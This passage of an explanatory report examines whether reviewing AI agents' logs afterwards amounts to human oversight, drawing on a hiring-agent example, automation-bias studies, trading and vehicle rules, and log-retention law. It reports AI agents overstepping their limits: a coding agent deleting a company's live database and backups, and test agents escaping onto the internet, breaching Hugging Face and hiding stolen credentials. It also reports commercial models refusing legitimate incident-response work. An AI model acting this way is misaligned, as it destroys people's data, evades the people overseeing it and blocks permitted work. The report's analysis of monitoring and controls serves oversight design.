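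A recruiter who spends a day on the log, at two minutes a decision, can review 240 of the 19,200 decisions, or 1.25%. If one decision in 1,000 is faulty and the faults are scattered at random, the chance that all 240 are sound is 0.999^240, or about 79%. The recruiter therefore has about a 21% chance of opening at least one of the day's 19 faulty decisions. Raising that chance to 95% would require reviewing about 2,995 decisions, which would take almost 100 hours.

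Those figures hold only if the recruiter recognises every fault on sight. If the recruiter recognises only half, the 21% falls to 11% and the 2,995 rises to 5,990. With an 11% chance of discovery each day, the recruiter takes almost nine working days on average to find the first fault, and by then the agent has made about 170 faulty decisions.

A fault with a common cause is much easier to find. Suppose the agent can't read one popular CV template and wrongly rejects the 5% of applicants who use it. A random sample of 240 decisions will include about a dozen of them, so the recruiter will almost certainly notice. But if the recruiter reads the log after the agent has finished for the day, 960 people have already received rejections. The recruiter could have prevented rejections by reading part of the log sooner, but not by reading more of it at the end of the day.

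The company can get some of that benefit without hiring anyone by spreading the same 240 reviews over the day. A recruiter who spends the second hour reading 30 decisions from the first has a 79% chance of reading at least one that is wrong because of the template. By the end of that hour, the agent has wrongly rejected 240 people rather than 960. Spreading out the reviews doesn't make the scattered faults more likely to be caught, because the recruiter still reads only one decision in 80.

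### Choosing which decisions to read

A random sample consists mostly of sound decisions. The recruiter could instead start with the decisions most likely to be wrong, such as scores just below the threshold or CVs from which the software extracted very little text. Suppose rules like these select 960 of the day's decisions, including 12 of the 19 faulty ones. If the recruiter draws all 240 from that group, the chance of opening at least one faulty decision rises from 21% to about 97%.

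The other seven faulty decisions look ordinary, and a recruiter who reads only what the rules select will never open them. Keeping 40 of the 240 reviews for random draws from the rest loses little, since the remaining 200 still have a 94% chance of including a fault. But those 40 have less than a 2% chance of including one of the seven. The random draws are mainly useful because they may eventually reveal a common fault that the rules don't cover.

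Software, including a second language model, can read all 19,200 entries, but false alarms then limit how quickly the recruiter can review what it flags. If the software catches 17 of the 19 faulty decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, the recruiter receives 976 flags, 959 of them false, and needs more than 32 hours to read them. For one recruiter to read all the flags in a day, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 1.2% of sound decisions, a far lower rate than the approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues achieved.

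Automated reading may help more by shortening the delay than by covering more of the log. Software that reads each entry within seconds can pause the agent after a run of strange scores, when it has processed a few dozen applications. The software can't recall the emails it flags, which a runtime check could have held before they were sent, but it can protect the applicants the agent hasn't reached yet. For those applicants, reading the log works as real-time control, though it is still after-the-fact review for the first few.

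### How well people notice an AI system's mistakes

All these calculations depend on what the recruiter notices, and experiments suggest that people who work with AI advice can adopt its biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates with recommendations from simulated AI models, some of which were biased towards candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. People given biased recommendations favoured the same group as the model up to 90% of the time. A recruiter who sees the agent's score before reading the CV could therefore approve the discrimination that the review is supposed to find.

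A more accurate agent may also make its reviewers less accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent longer on each CV and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. A reviewer has very little reason to stay alert when an agent is wrong once in 1,000 decisions.

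People are more likely to miss faults when faults are rare, even if they are looking carefully. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching an image is different from judging a CV, but faults would be even rarer for a recruiter who reads 240 decisions a day and meets a faulty one about once every four days. Planting mistakes, suggested earlier as a way to test the reviewer, might therefore also improve the review. Twenty planted wrong rejections among the day's 240 decisions would give the recruiter one to find roughly every 25 minutes.

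The effort of correcting an error also affects whether reviewers flag it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Jacob Beck and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling images. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. If reopening an application means filling in three forms and writing to a manager, the recruiter will probably decide that fewer applications need reopening.

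In most of these studies, people used AI advice while doing a task, whereas the Friday reviewer looks for mistakes in finished work. Checking finished work may be easier, but participants in Dai and colleagues' study who checked finished records still missed most of the alterations.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent removed the database and the backups stored with it in a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day.

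An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary puts the outage at 30 hours.

The hiring agent makes six decisions in nine seconds. Someone watching the coding agent would have had to read its request, realise that it affected live data and stop it before it went through. A stop button would have been nearly useless because there was no later request to block.

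The harm at PocketOS was complete before anyone could have read the log entry for the deletion. Crane knew about the deletion within a day at most, and reviewing the log faster would have shortened the outage by a few hours at most.

The record of the call to Railway established what the agent had deleted, but much of the explanation came from the agent, which generated the "confession" in Crane's title when asked to account for itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* recommends caution about the details for that reason. In that version of events, the agent found that two sets of login details didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that PocketOS had not realised allowed this.

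Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway allowed a single call to delete a volume without confirmation, and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. A confirmation step would probably have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it only an inconvenience. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, and The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered. The recovery doesn't strengthen the case for later review, because a log of the deletion doesn't contain the car rental firms' deleted bookings.

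### Two weeks from the first alert to the breach

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, unfolded slowly enough for people to intervene. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
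| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service. They take the service offline. |
| 7 July | The tests resume on a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. |
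| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion. |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the breach to learn that its agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July did not concern Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026) calls this a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. It also shows why a second record matters. OpenAI's files and Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials each contained only part of the evidence, and people connected the agents to the intrusion by comparing the two.

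The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, is a bigger problem for supporters of log review, because staff reviewed the evidence soon enough but misjudged it. They correctly worked out that agents in a test were using an internal service to exchange messages, but let the test continue. OpenAI says the significance of those messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

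OpenAI's monitoring software now reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible for a research laboratory, but the hiring agent needed only an hour to process all of the logistics company's applications. An employer using the rule would need much shorter limits, or software that pauses the agent before asking a person. OpenAI is itself working on tools that would end a test when nobody answers an alert.

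OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it understood the incident. Whoever received the page would also have had to take it more seriously than the staff did in June. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave this way.

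### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. One person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed about 147 hours to read them all. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log in hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

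The log showed how the agents behaved. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of their actions failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Nobody could have learned this from the damage alone. It helps in judging how much harm the agents were likely to do, although they still copied private data.

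According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials and other secrets that the team later recovered, because the agents had encoded the rest. Some commercial language models also refused to help because their safety rules did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers. A company that plans to have a model read its logs in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will do it.

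In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face credited AI-assisted detection with connecting the signals that revealed the compromise. Its later timeline, as noze summarises it, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody prioritised them highly enough or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions, and they remained active until the security team cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

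Hugging Face's experience is mixed evidence for after-the-fact review. Its records were good enough to reconstruct an attack of this size and rule out tampering with its published models, but they didn't prevent the theft of credentials and data over the weekend, even though some warnings were available at the time.

### Trading rules for machine speed

Financial regulators faced software that acts faster than people long before AI agents became common. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to buy or sell and sends the orders itself, often thousands of them in a second. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets out what investment firms must have in place to trade this way:

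- Pre-trade limits: software must block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. It must also switch off a strategy that has repeated itself a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Live monitoring: the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk control function must watch the firm's activity in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that caused them.
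- A kill function: the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.
- Stored order records: firms that use high-frequency techniques must keep detailed records of their orders in time sequence, for regulators to examine.

Nobody has to approve individual orders. People set the limits, watch the overall activity and can stop everything, while software handles whatever must happen in less than a second. The regulation also requires continuous after-the-fact review. Firms must run checks after each trade and act on what they find, which may mean shutting down the algorithm.

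Regulators and traders usually cite an American case from before these rules. Knight Capital was one of the largest share traders in the United States. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused its system to send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the charges.

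Knight had a written warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, nobody reviewed them before the opening. If someone had read and understood one of the first emails, the firm would have had over an hour to find the fault.

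Staff were also monitoring trading live, but this did not prevent the firm's collapse. According to the SEC, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened, but could not quickly work out where it came from. Their monitoring tool relied entirely on people noticing problems and had no link to the system that sent the orders, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed a safe limit. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

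The Knight case is evidence that live supervision isn't always safer than reading records. The emails would have been enough to prevent the losses if someone had read them before trading started, whereas the people who watched the losses in real time couldn't stop them for 45 minutes. Finance Magnates reports that the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate automatic control at the last point before orders left the firm, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note on the SEC's order by the law firm WilmerHale, says firms should have controls that halt a system when it starts to malfunction.

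### Recorders in aircraft and automated cars

People who argue about agents' logs often compare them to an aircraft's "black box". Large airliners carry recorders that store cockpit audio and readings such as speed, altitude and control positions. Investigators use these recordings after an accident to find out what happened, and their findings have made later flights safer. But the recorders don't protect passengers on the current flight, who rely on pilots, cockpit warnings and air traffic control.

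Airlines' routine analysis of flight data is a better comparison for the Friday review. EU rules require it for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, even when there has been no accident. An airline might discover that its crews often approach a certain runway too fast, and change their training. The rules also require these programmes to be non-punitive, so that crews have less reason to resist them. Even an airline with a good programme still needs pilots to fly its aeroplanes.

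Cars that drive themselves in some conditions must carry recorders too. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver steering. The car must record when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These entries are meant to show whether the car or the driver was in control at a given moment. They resemble the power-to-intervene field in applicant 417's full entry.

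The same regulation also requires live controls. The driver must be able to take over by steering or braking, and the car must check that the driver is available. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must stop safely on its own. This last requirement deals with inattentive overseers better than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act, because the safe outcome doesn't depend on the person reacting.

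### What carries over to AI agents

In trading, aviation and automated driving, records accompany live controls, and a firm cannot drop the controls because it keeps good records. The rules do not require a person to approve every order or every turn of the wheel. They are closest to the view that divides the work between automatic checks and people, but they also require that somebody be able to stop the system while it runs.

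This is better evidence about sound policy than about what Article 14 requires. A defender of after-the-fact review can point out that EU lawmakers have required live monitoring in other rules, down to the number of seconds, but put nothing so specific in the AI Act. A critic can reply that the Act covers systems as different as exam marking and border control, so a single time limit would have made little sense. Neither argument seems strong enough to settle what Article 14 requires.

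The software firm could easily adopt one rule from trading by making the hiring agent stop after every 200 decisions until a recruiter has read ten of them and restarted it. For the pile of 2,400 applications, this would mean 12 stops of 20 minutes each, so the job would take five hours instead of one, which most employers could accept. A recruiter who recognises the fault would discover the CV template that spoils 5% of decisions after about 500 decisions on average. By then, about 25 people would have been denied a fair reading.

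The comparison is weaker in other respects. Trading limits work because the dangerous quantities are numbers that software can check immediately. An order at ten times the market price is almost certainly a mistake, but a score of 41 out of 100 may be fair. The company can set limits on the rejection rate for a batch, which would catch a sudden fault but miss an unfair decision about one person.

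Accidents and trading losses are also obvious. Knight was losing its own money and knew within minutes that something was badly wrong. After an aircraft crashes, investigators read the recorder. A wrong rejection causes the company no visible loss, and no event prompts anyone to open the log, so reviews of an agent's decisions have to happen on a schedule.

Agents can also do a wider range of things. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents, unlike traditional automation, can create and carry out new sequences of actions and change their tactics as they go. A trading firm knows its algorithm will send orders, so it can decide in advance what a bad order looks like. PocketOS had set no limit on deleting storage volumes because it did not know its agent could delete them. The hiring agent has five tools and a fixed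 routine, so in this respect it is more like a trading algorithm than a general coding agent. A company can keep it that way by not giving it more tools.

The last difference favours the employer, because a rejection email can wait. A share order may be worthless a few seconds late and an aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, so those regimes have to work at machine speed. With the one-day hold suggested earlier, a recruiter who reads a random 240 decisions will almost certainly discover the unreadable CV template while all 960 rejections are still in the queue. The software can then find everyone who used the template, and the agent can score them again before any of them hears from the company. Most of the 19 scattered mistakes would still go out, because the recruiter would not have read those decisions.

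## How long logs are kept and how they serve as evidence

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but people may have years to bring a claim, so a log needed as evidence may be deleted before anyone sues. Courts can sometimes hold a missing log against the company, but data protection law forbids companies to keep everything indefinitely in case of a lawsuit.

### Retention periods and time limits

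EU law lets each member state set its own time limit for discrimination claims. A rejected applicant in Germany normally has two months to claim compensation in writing and then three more to sue, so a log kept for six months lasts just long enough. In France, the limit is five years from when the discrimination came to light, so an employer could receive a claim four years after deleting the relevant log.

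American rules match the retention period more closely to the time allowed for complaints. Under federal law, private employers must generally keep job applications and other hiring records for a year, and applicants have 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a job discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announces rules, in force since 1 October 2025, that require employers to keep employment records, including data from automated-decision systems, for at least four years. According to the compliance firm J. J. Keller, the previous standard was two years, and the new rules also bind firms that recruit on an employer's behalf.

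| Type of claim | Minimum retention period | Time to bring a claim | 14 months after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Germany | 6 months (AI Act) | 2 months to claim in writing, then 3 to sue | Normally too late |
| Discrimination, France | 6 months (AI Act) | 5 years from discovery | In time, but the log may be gone |
| Discrimination, US federal law | 1 year | Usually 180 or 300 days to complain | Usually too late |
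| Discrimination, California | 4 years | 3 years to complain, then 1 year to sue | In time, and the log should exist |

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a French regulator could argue that a hiring system's logs need to be kept much longer. The draft European standard would require this where the harm is irreversible.

American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, have long had stricter rules. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, they must keep ledgers and other core records for six years, and most other records, including orders and business messages, for three. A firm that stores these records electronically must either use a format that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate an altered or deleted original. Since late 2021 the Commission has fined firms more than $2 billion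 in total, largely because staff discussed business on personal phones and the firms kept no record of the messages.

### An applicant who sues after 14 months

Suppose the logistics company is in France and its agent rejects applicant 417, who is 57, on 11 January 2028. The company deletes the log in July, as soon as the six months end. In February 2029, a former recruiter tells the applicant that the agent marked down older people. The applicant sues on 11 March, 14 months after the rejection and eight months after the deletion.

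The applicant still has the CV, the job advertisement and the rejection email. The log would have shown the score of 41, the ratings behind it and the scores of the other 2,399 applicants. Anyone trying to find out whether age made a difference would need those records.

Under EU discrimination law, the applicant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. If they do, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice deal with people who can't establish those facts because the employer has the information.

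The earlier case concerned Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Staff could not tell how the company calculated them, but figures for 157 workers showed that men earned on average 6.85% more than women. In its 1989 ruling, quoted by ERA, the Academy of European Law, the Court held that an employer must prove its pay practice is not discriminatory if the system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a female worker shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. According to a copy of the judgment published by the Czech government, the Court reasoned that an employee facing such a system can only establish an average difference, and that requiring more would deprive the employee of effective legal protection.

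A scoring agent that nobody can explain closely resembles Danfoss's pay system. But the applicant still needs the averages, and the company has deleted the scores needed to calculate them. If the company still uses the same version of the agent in 2029, its recent logs may show the same pattern. A court would then have to decide how much it can infer from those logs about January 2028.

The other case began when the German company Speech Design twice rejected Galina Meister for a software job without interviewing her or giving reasons. Meister suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person hired. EU law gives a rejected applicant no right to that information, according to a press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012). However, a national court may treat an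 employer's refusal to give any access to information as one factor supporting a presumption of discrimination. It may also consider that the employer did not dispute the applicant's qualifications but still offered no interview. Meister lost in the German Federal Labour Court the following year.

The logistics company is in a better position than Speech Design because it deleted the log on a fixed schedule before anyone complained, so it is not withholding anything. The applicant could reply that six months was too short in a country where people have five years to sue, and a judge might well agree. But *Meister* concerned a refusal to disclose information, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to routine deletion.

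The outcome may therefore depend much more on who has the burden of proof than on what the agent did. If the applicant can't establish enough facts, the claim fails even if the agent was biased. If the burden moves to the company, it has to prove that age played no part without the log it deleted, which was its best evidence. A company that is confident in its agent has good reason to keep the log for as long as applicants can sue.

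An American federal court would ask whether the company should have expected a lawsuit when it deleted the log. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for expected litigation may have to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling a jury to presume they were unfavourable. Routine deletion before any complaint would normally not be penalised under Rule 37(e), although in California it would break the four-year rule.

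### Claims for defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, even without proof of fault. EU lawmakers revised the old rules partly because injured people had trouble gathering evidence as products became more complex, according to recitals on EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* page.

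The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 directive. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which left products marketed on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

Only a natural person can suffer the damage it covers, which consists of:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
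- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Losing the chance of a job is not on the list. A rejected applicant could claim only by proving that the rejection caused harm such as medically recognised depression, which would be very difficult. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, could not have claimed under the Directive either, because the company is not a natural person and its data was for professional use.

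The Directive is more useful to someone whose personal agent, told to tidy a computer, deletes ten years of family photographs. Suppose the developer first sold the agent in March 2027, it deletes the photographs in June 2028, and the owner finds out in January 2029. The owner has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. That gives them until at least January 2032. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, which in this case is March 2037, unless the owner has sued by then. For personal injuries that take a long time to appear, the limit is 25 years.

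Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, in which case a developer could not hand over thousands of tool calls without explanation.

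If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 of the Directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under one of the Directive's recitals, this includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. A manufacturer that omits the logging required by Article 12 of the AI Act from a medical device, for example, could therefore face this presumption and have to rebut it without a log.

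The presumption for failing to disclose evidence may not help the owner if the developer has no log. The AI Act doesn't require logs from the agent that deleted the photographs, because it is not high-risk, and a developer that never made a log has none at its disposal. The owner could still argue that deleting the photographs was an obvious malfunction, which also leads to a presumption of defectiveness. If that argument fails, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the owner shows that what they are trying to prove is likely.

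Article 9 also covers only the defendant's records. If the developer is the defendant, Article 9 doesn't cover records held by a company that merely used the agent. A supplier whose model made the agent defective can also be a defendant, so the claimant may be able to get the supplier's copies of the calls to that model.

Rejected applicants have nothing comparable. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

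### Getting a log admitted in an American court

Suppose the parent group uses the same agent in California and still has the log when an applicant sues in federal court. Whoever wants to use the log must authenticate it, which means offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they say it is. An engineer who knows how the system writes its entries can provide this evidence by testifying. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) allows a written certificate in place of the witness for records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) allows one for copies verified by a method such as comparing hashes.

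The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made outside court when they are offered to prove that what they assert is true. Courts usually hold that an entry written automatically, such as the time of an email, isn't hearsay because no person made a statement. A recruiter's note that "417 lacks experience" is a person's statement, but the company could still use it under the exception for business records if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, as a regular practice of the business, and nothing suggests that it is untrustworthy.

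The applicant can use the company's log as evidence more easily than the company can. The company can hardly call its own log a forgery after handing it over, and American law generally does not treat a party's own statements as hearsay when the opposing side uses them.

Courts do not always accept certificates as enough to authenticate electronic records. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 on a rule that lets parties authenticate evidence by showing that a process or system produces accurate results. The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 cases. In a New York case, a certificate for spreadsheets of encrypted messages was insufficient because it did not establish their origins or reliability. In Mississippi, a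 court refused to treat data about a delivery lorry's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as a way to authenticate the evidence. The sample is small and covers only disputes that led to a written opinion on this rule, but it suggests that a company should keep someone available who can explain its logging software. If the software firm's only expert on the 2028 version leaves in 2030, the log may be harder to use as evidence even though every entry survives.

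European judges generally have more freedom to decide how much weight a record deserves, so disputes over whether to admit it matter less. Under EU law, if an approved provider has issued a qualified electronic timestamp for a log, courts presume that the timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since. This presumption gives added legal weight to the outside checkpoints that make a log tamper-evident.

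### What the log leaves to witnesses

An authentic, accurate log can prove that the agent gave applicant 417 a score of 41, which version produced it, and that the mail server accepted a rejection email at 09:14. Judging whether 41 was a fair score requires other evidence, such as testimony from someone who knows the work or a test of how the agent scores similar CVs.

People also have to explain their own part in the decision. The log may record that recruiter R7 set the threshold at 60, but R7 would have to testify about why, and about whether anyone had warned the company that the agent treated older applicants unfairly. If a later entry shows that R7 clicked "reviewed" after four seconds, the applicant's lawyer could question R7 about it, since R7 may have read the application earlier on paper or not at all.

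American courts face a harder problem if the company uses the score as evidence that the applicant was unqualified, because the score then serves the same purpose as an expert witness's opinion. Under Rule 702, a human expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the other side can question the expert. An employee who prints out the agent's score may know nothing about how the agent produced it. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover such a case, and that a certificate of authenticity does not make the output reliable.

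The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Its draft, revised in May 2026, would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would ordinarily still have to provide an expert to explain how the system works, and would have to notify the other side in advance. Under the accompanying note, courts would review what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A company with sparse logs would therefore find it harder to rely on its agent's conclusions. These requirements would not apply to an email's timestamp, because it isn't an expert opinion.

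Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published the first version in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, called it overly broad. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further, and in June its parent committee took no action. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

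Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI systems. He points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Solum 2026). If the agent's stated reason for rejecting applicant 417 counted as hearsay, the company would need an exception to use it as proof of the real reason. That seems sensible, because an agent can easily generate a plausible explanation. The existing exceptions would still let in some AI statements.

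### The duty not to keep too much

The easiest way to avoid missing logs is to keep every log for as long as anyone could sue. Five years of the parent group's full entries would fit on one ordinary drive, so storage space would not be an obstacle.

The GDPR is the main limit on keeping logs. Its principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its purpose requires. Its principle of storage limitation forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period. The company can justify the first six months by its duty under the AI Act, but after that it needs a reason of its own. The possibility of a lawsuit is a weak reason to keep 2,400 full CVs for five years, because very few of the applicants will sue.

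The GDPR does allow data to be kept for legal claims. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, but not where an organisation needs the data to bring or defend a claim. Under Article 18, a person who needs their data for a claim can require an organisation to keep it, even if the organisation no longer needs it. Applicant 417 could have saved the relevant entries by writing to the company before July 2028, but did not yet suspect anything.

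A company can be fined for keeping too much log data or too little. Keeping too much can break the GDPR's principles, and the fine for that is up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, which is higher than the AI Act's maximum for deleting a log too early. The company should therefore record why it chose its retention period, for each field if necessary.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

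A copyright lawsuit has shown how far a court may go to preserve logs. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT's output to see how often it reproduced their work.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused a request to preserve all of these logs and asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws let them do so. By May it had still not said whether it would preserve those conversations without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or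 a privacy law required it.

The order affected people with no connection to the dispute. According to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, it covered temporary chats and output supplied to paying customers through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about an illness and deleted the conversation could no longer assume it was gone.

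The parties later negotiated a narrower arrangement. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that the court approved it on 9 October 2025, ending the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving data for selected accounts.

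Courts can also order a company to give the logs it has kept to its opponents in a lawsuit. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), Wang found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, since those details would be removed and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the data. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

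In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI replied that the allegations are "blatantly false" and that the publishers are trying to invade users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). No ruling on that request appears to have been published as of early December. The main copyright dispute was also undecided in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

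These logs contain conversations, while an agent's log mostly records actions. But the full entry for applicant 417 includes text from a CV, so an order like Wang's could affect applicants in much the same way. Such an order could also override a promise to delete an agent's log after six months.

### Keeping less for longer

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping some parts of a log longer than others. A French employer might divide the hiring log like this:

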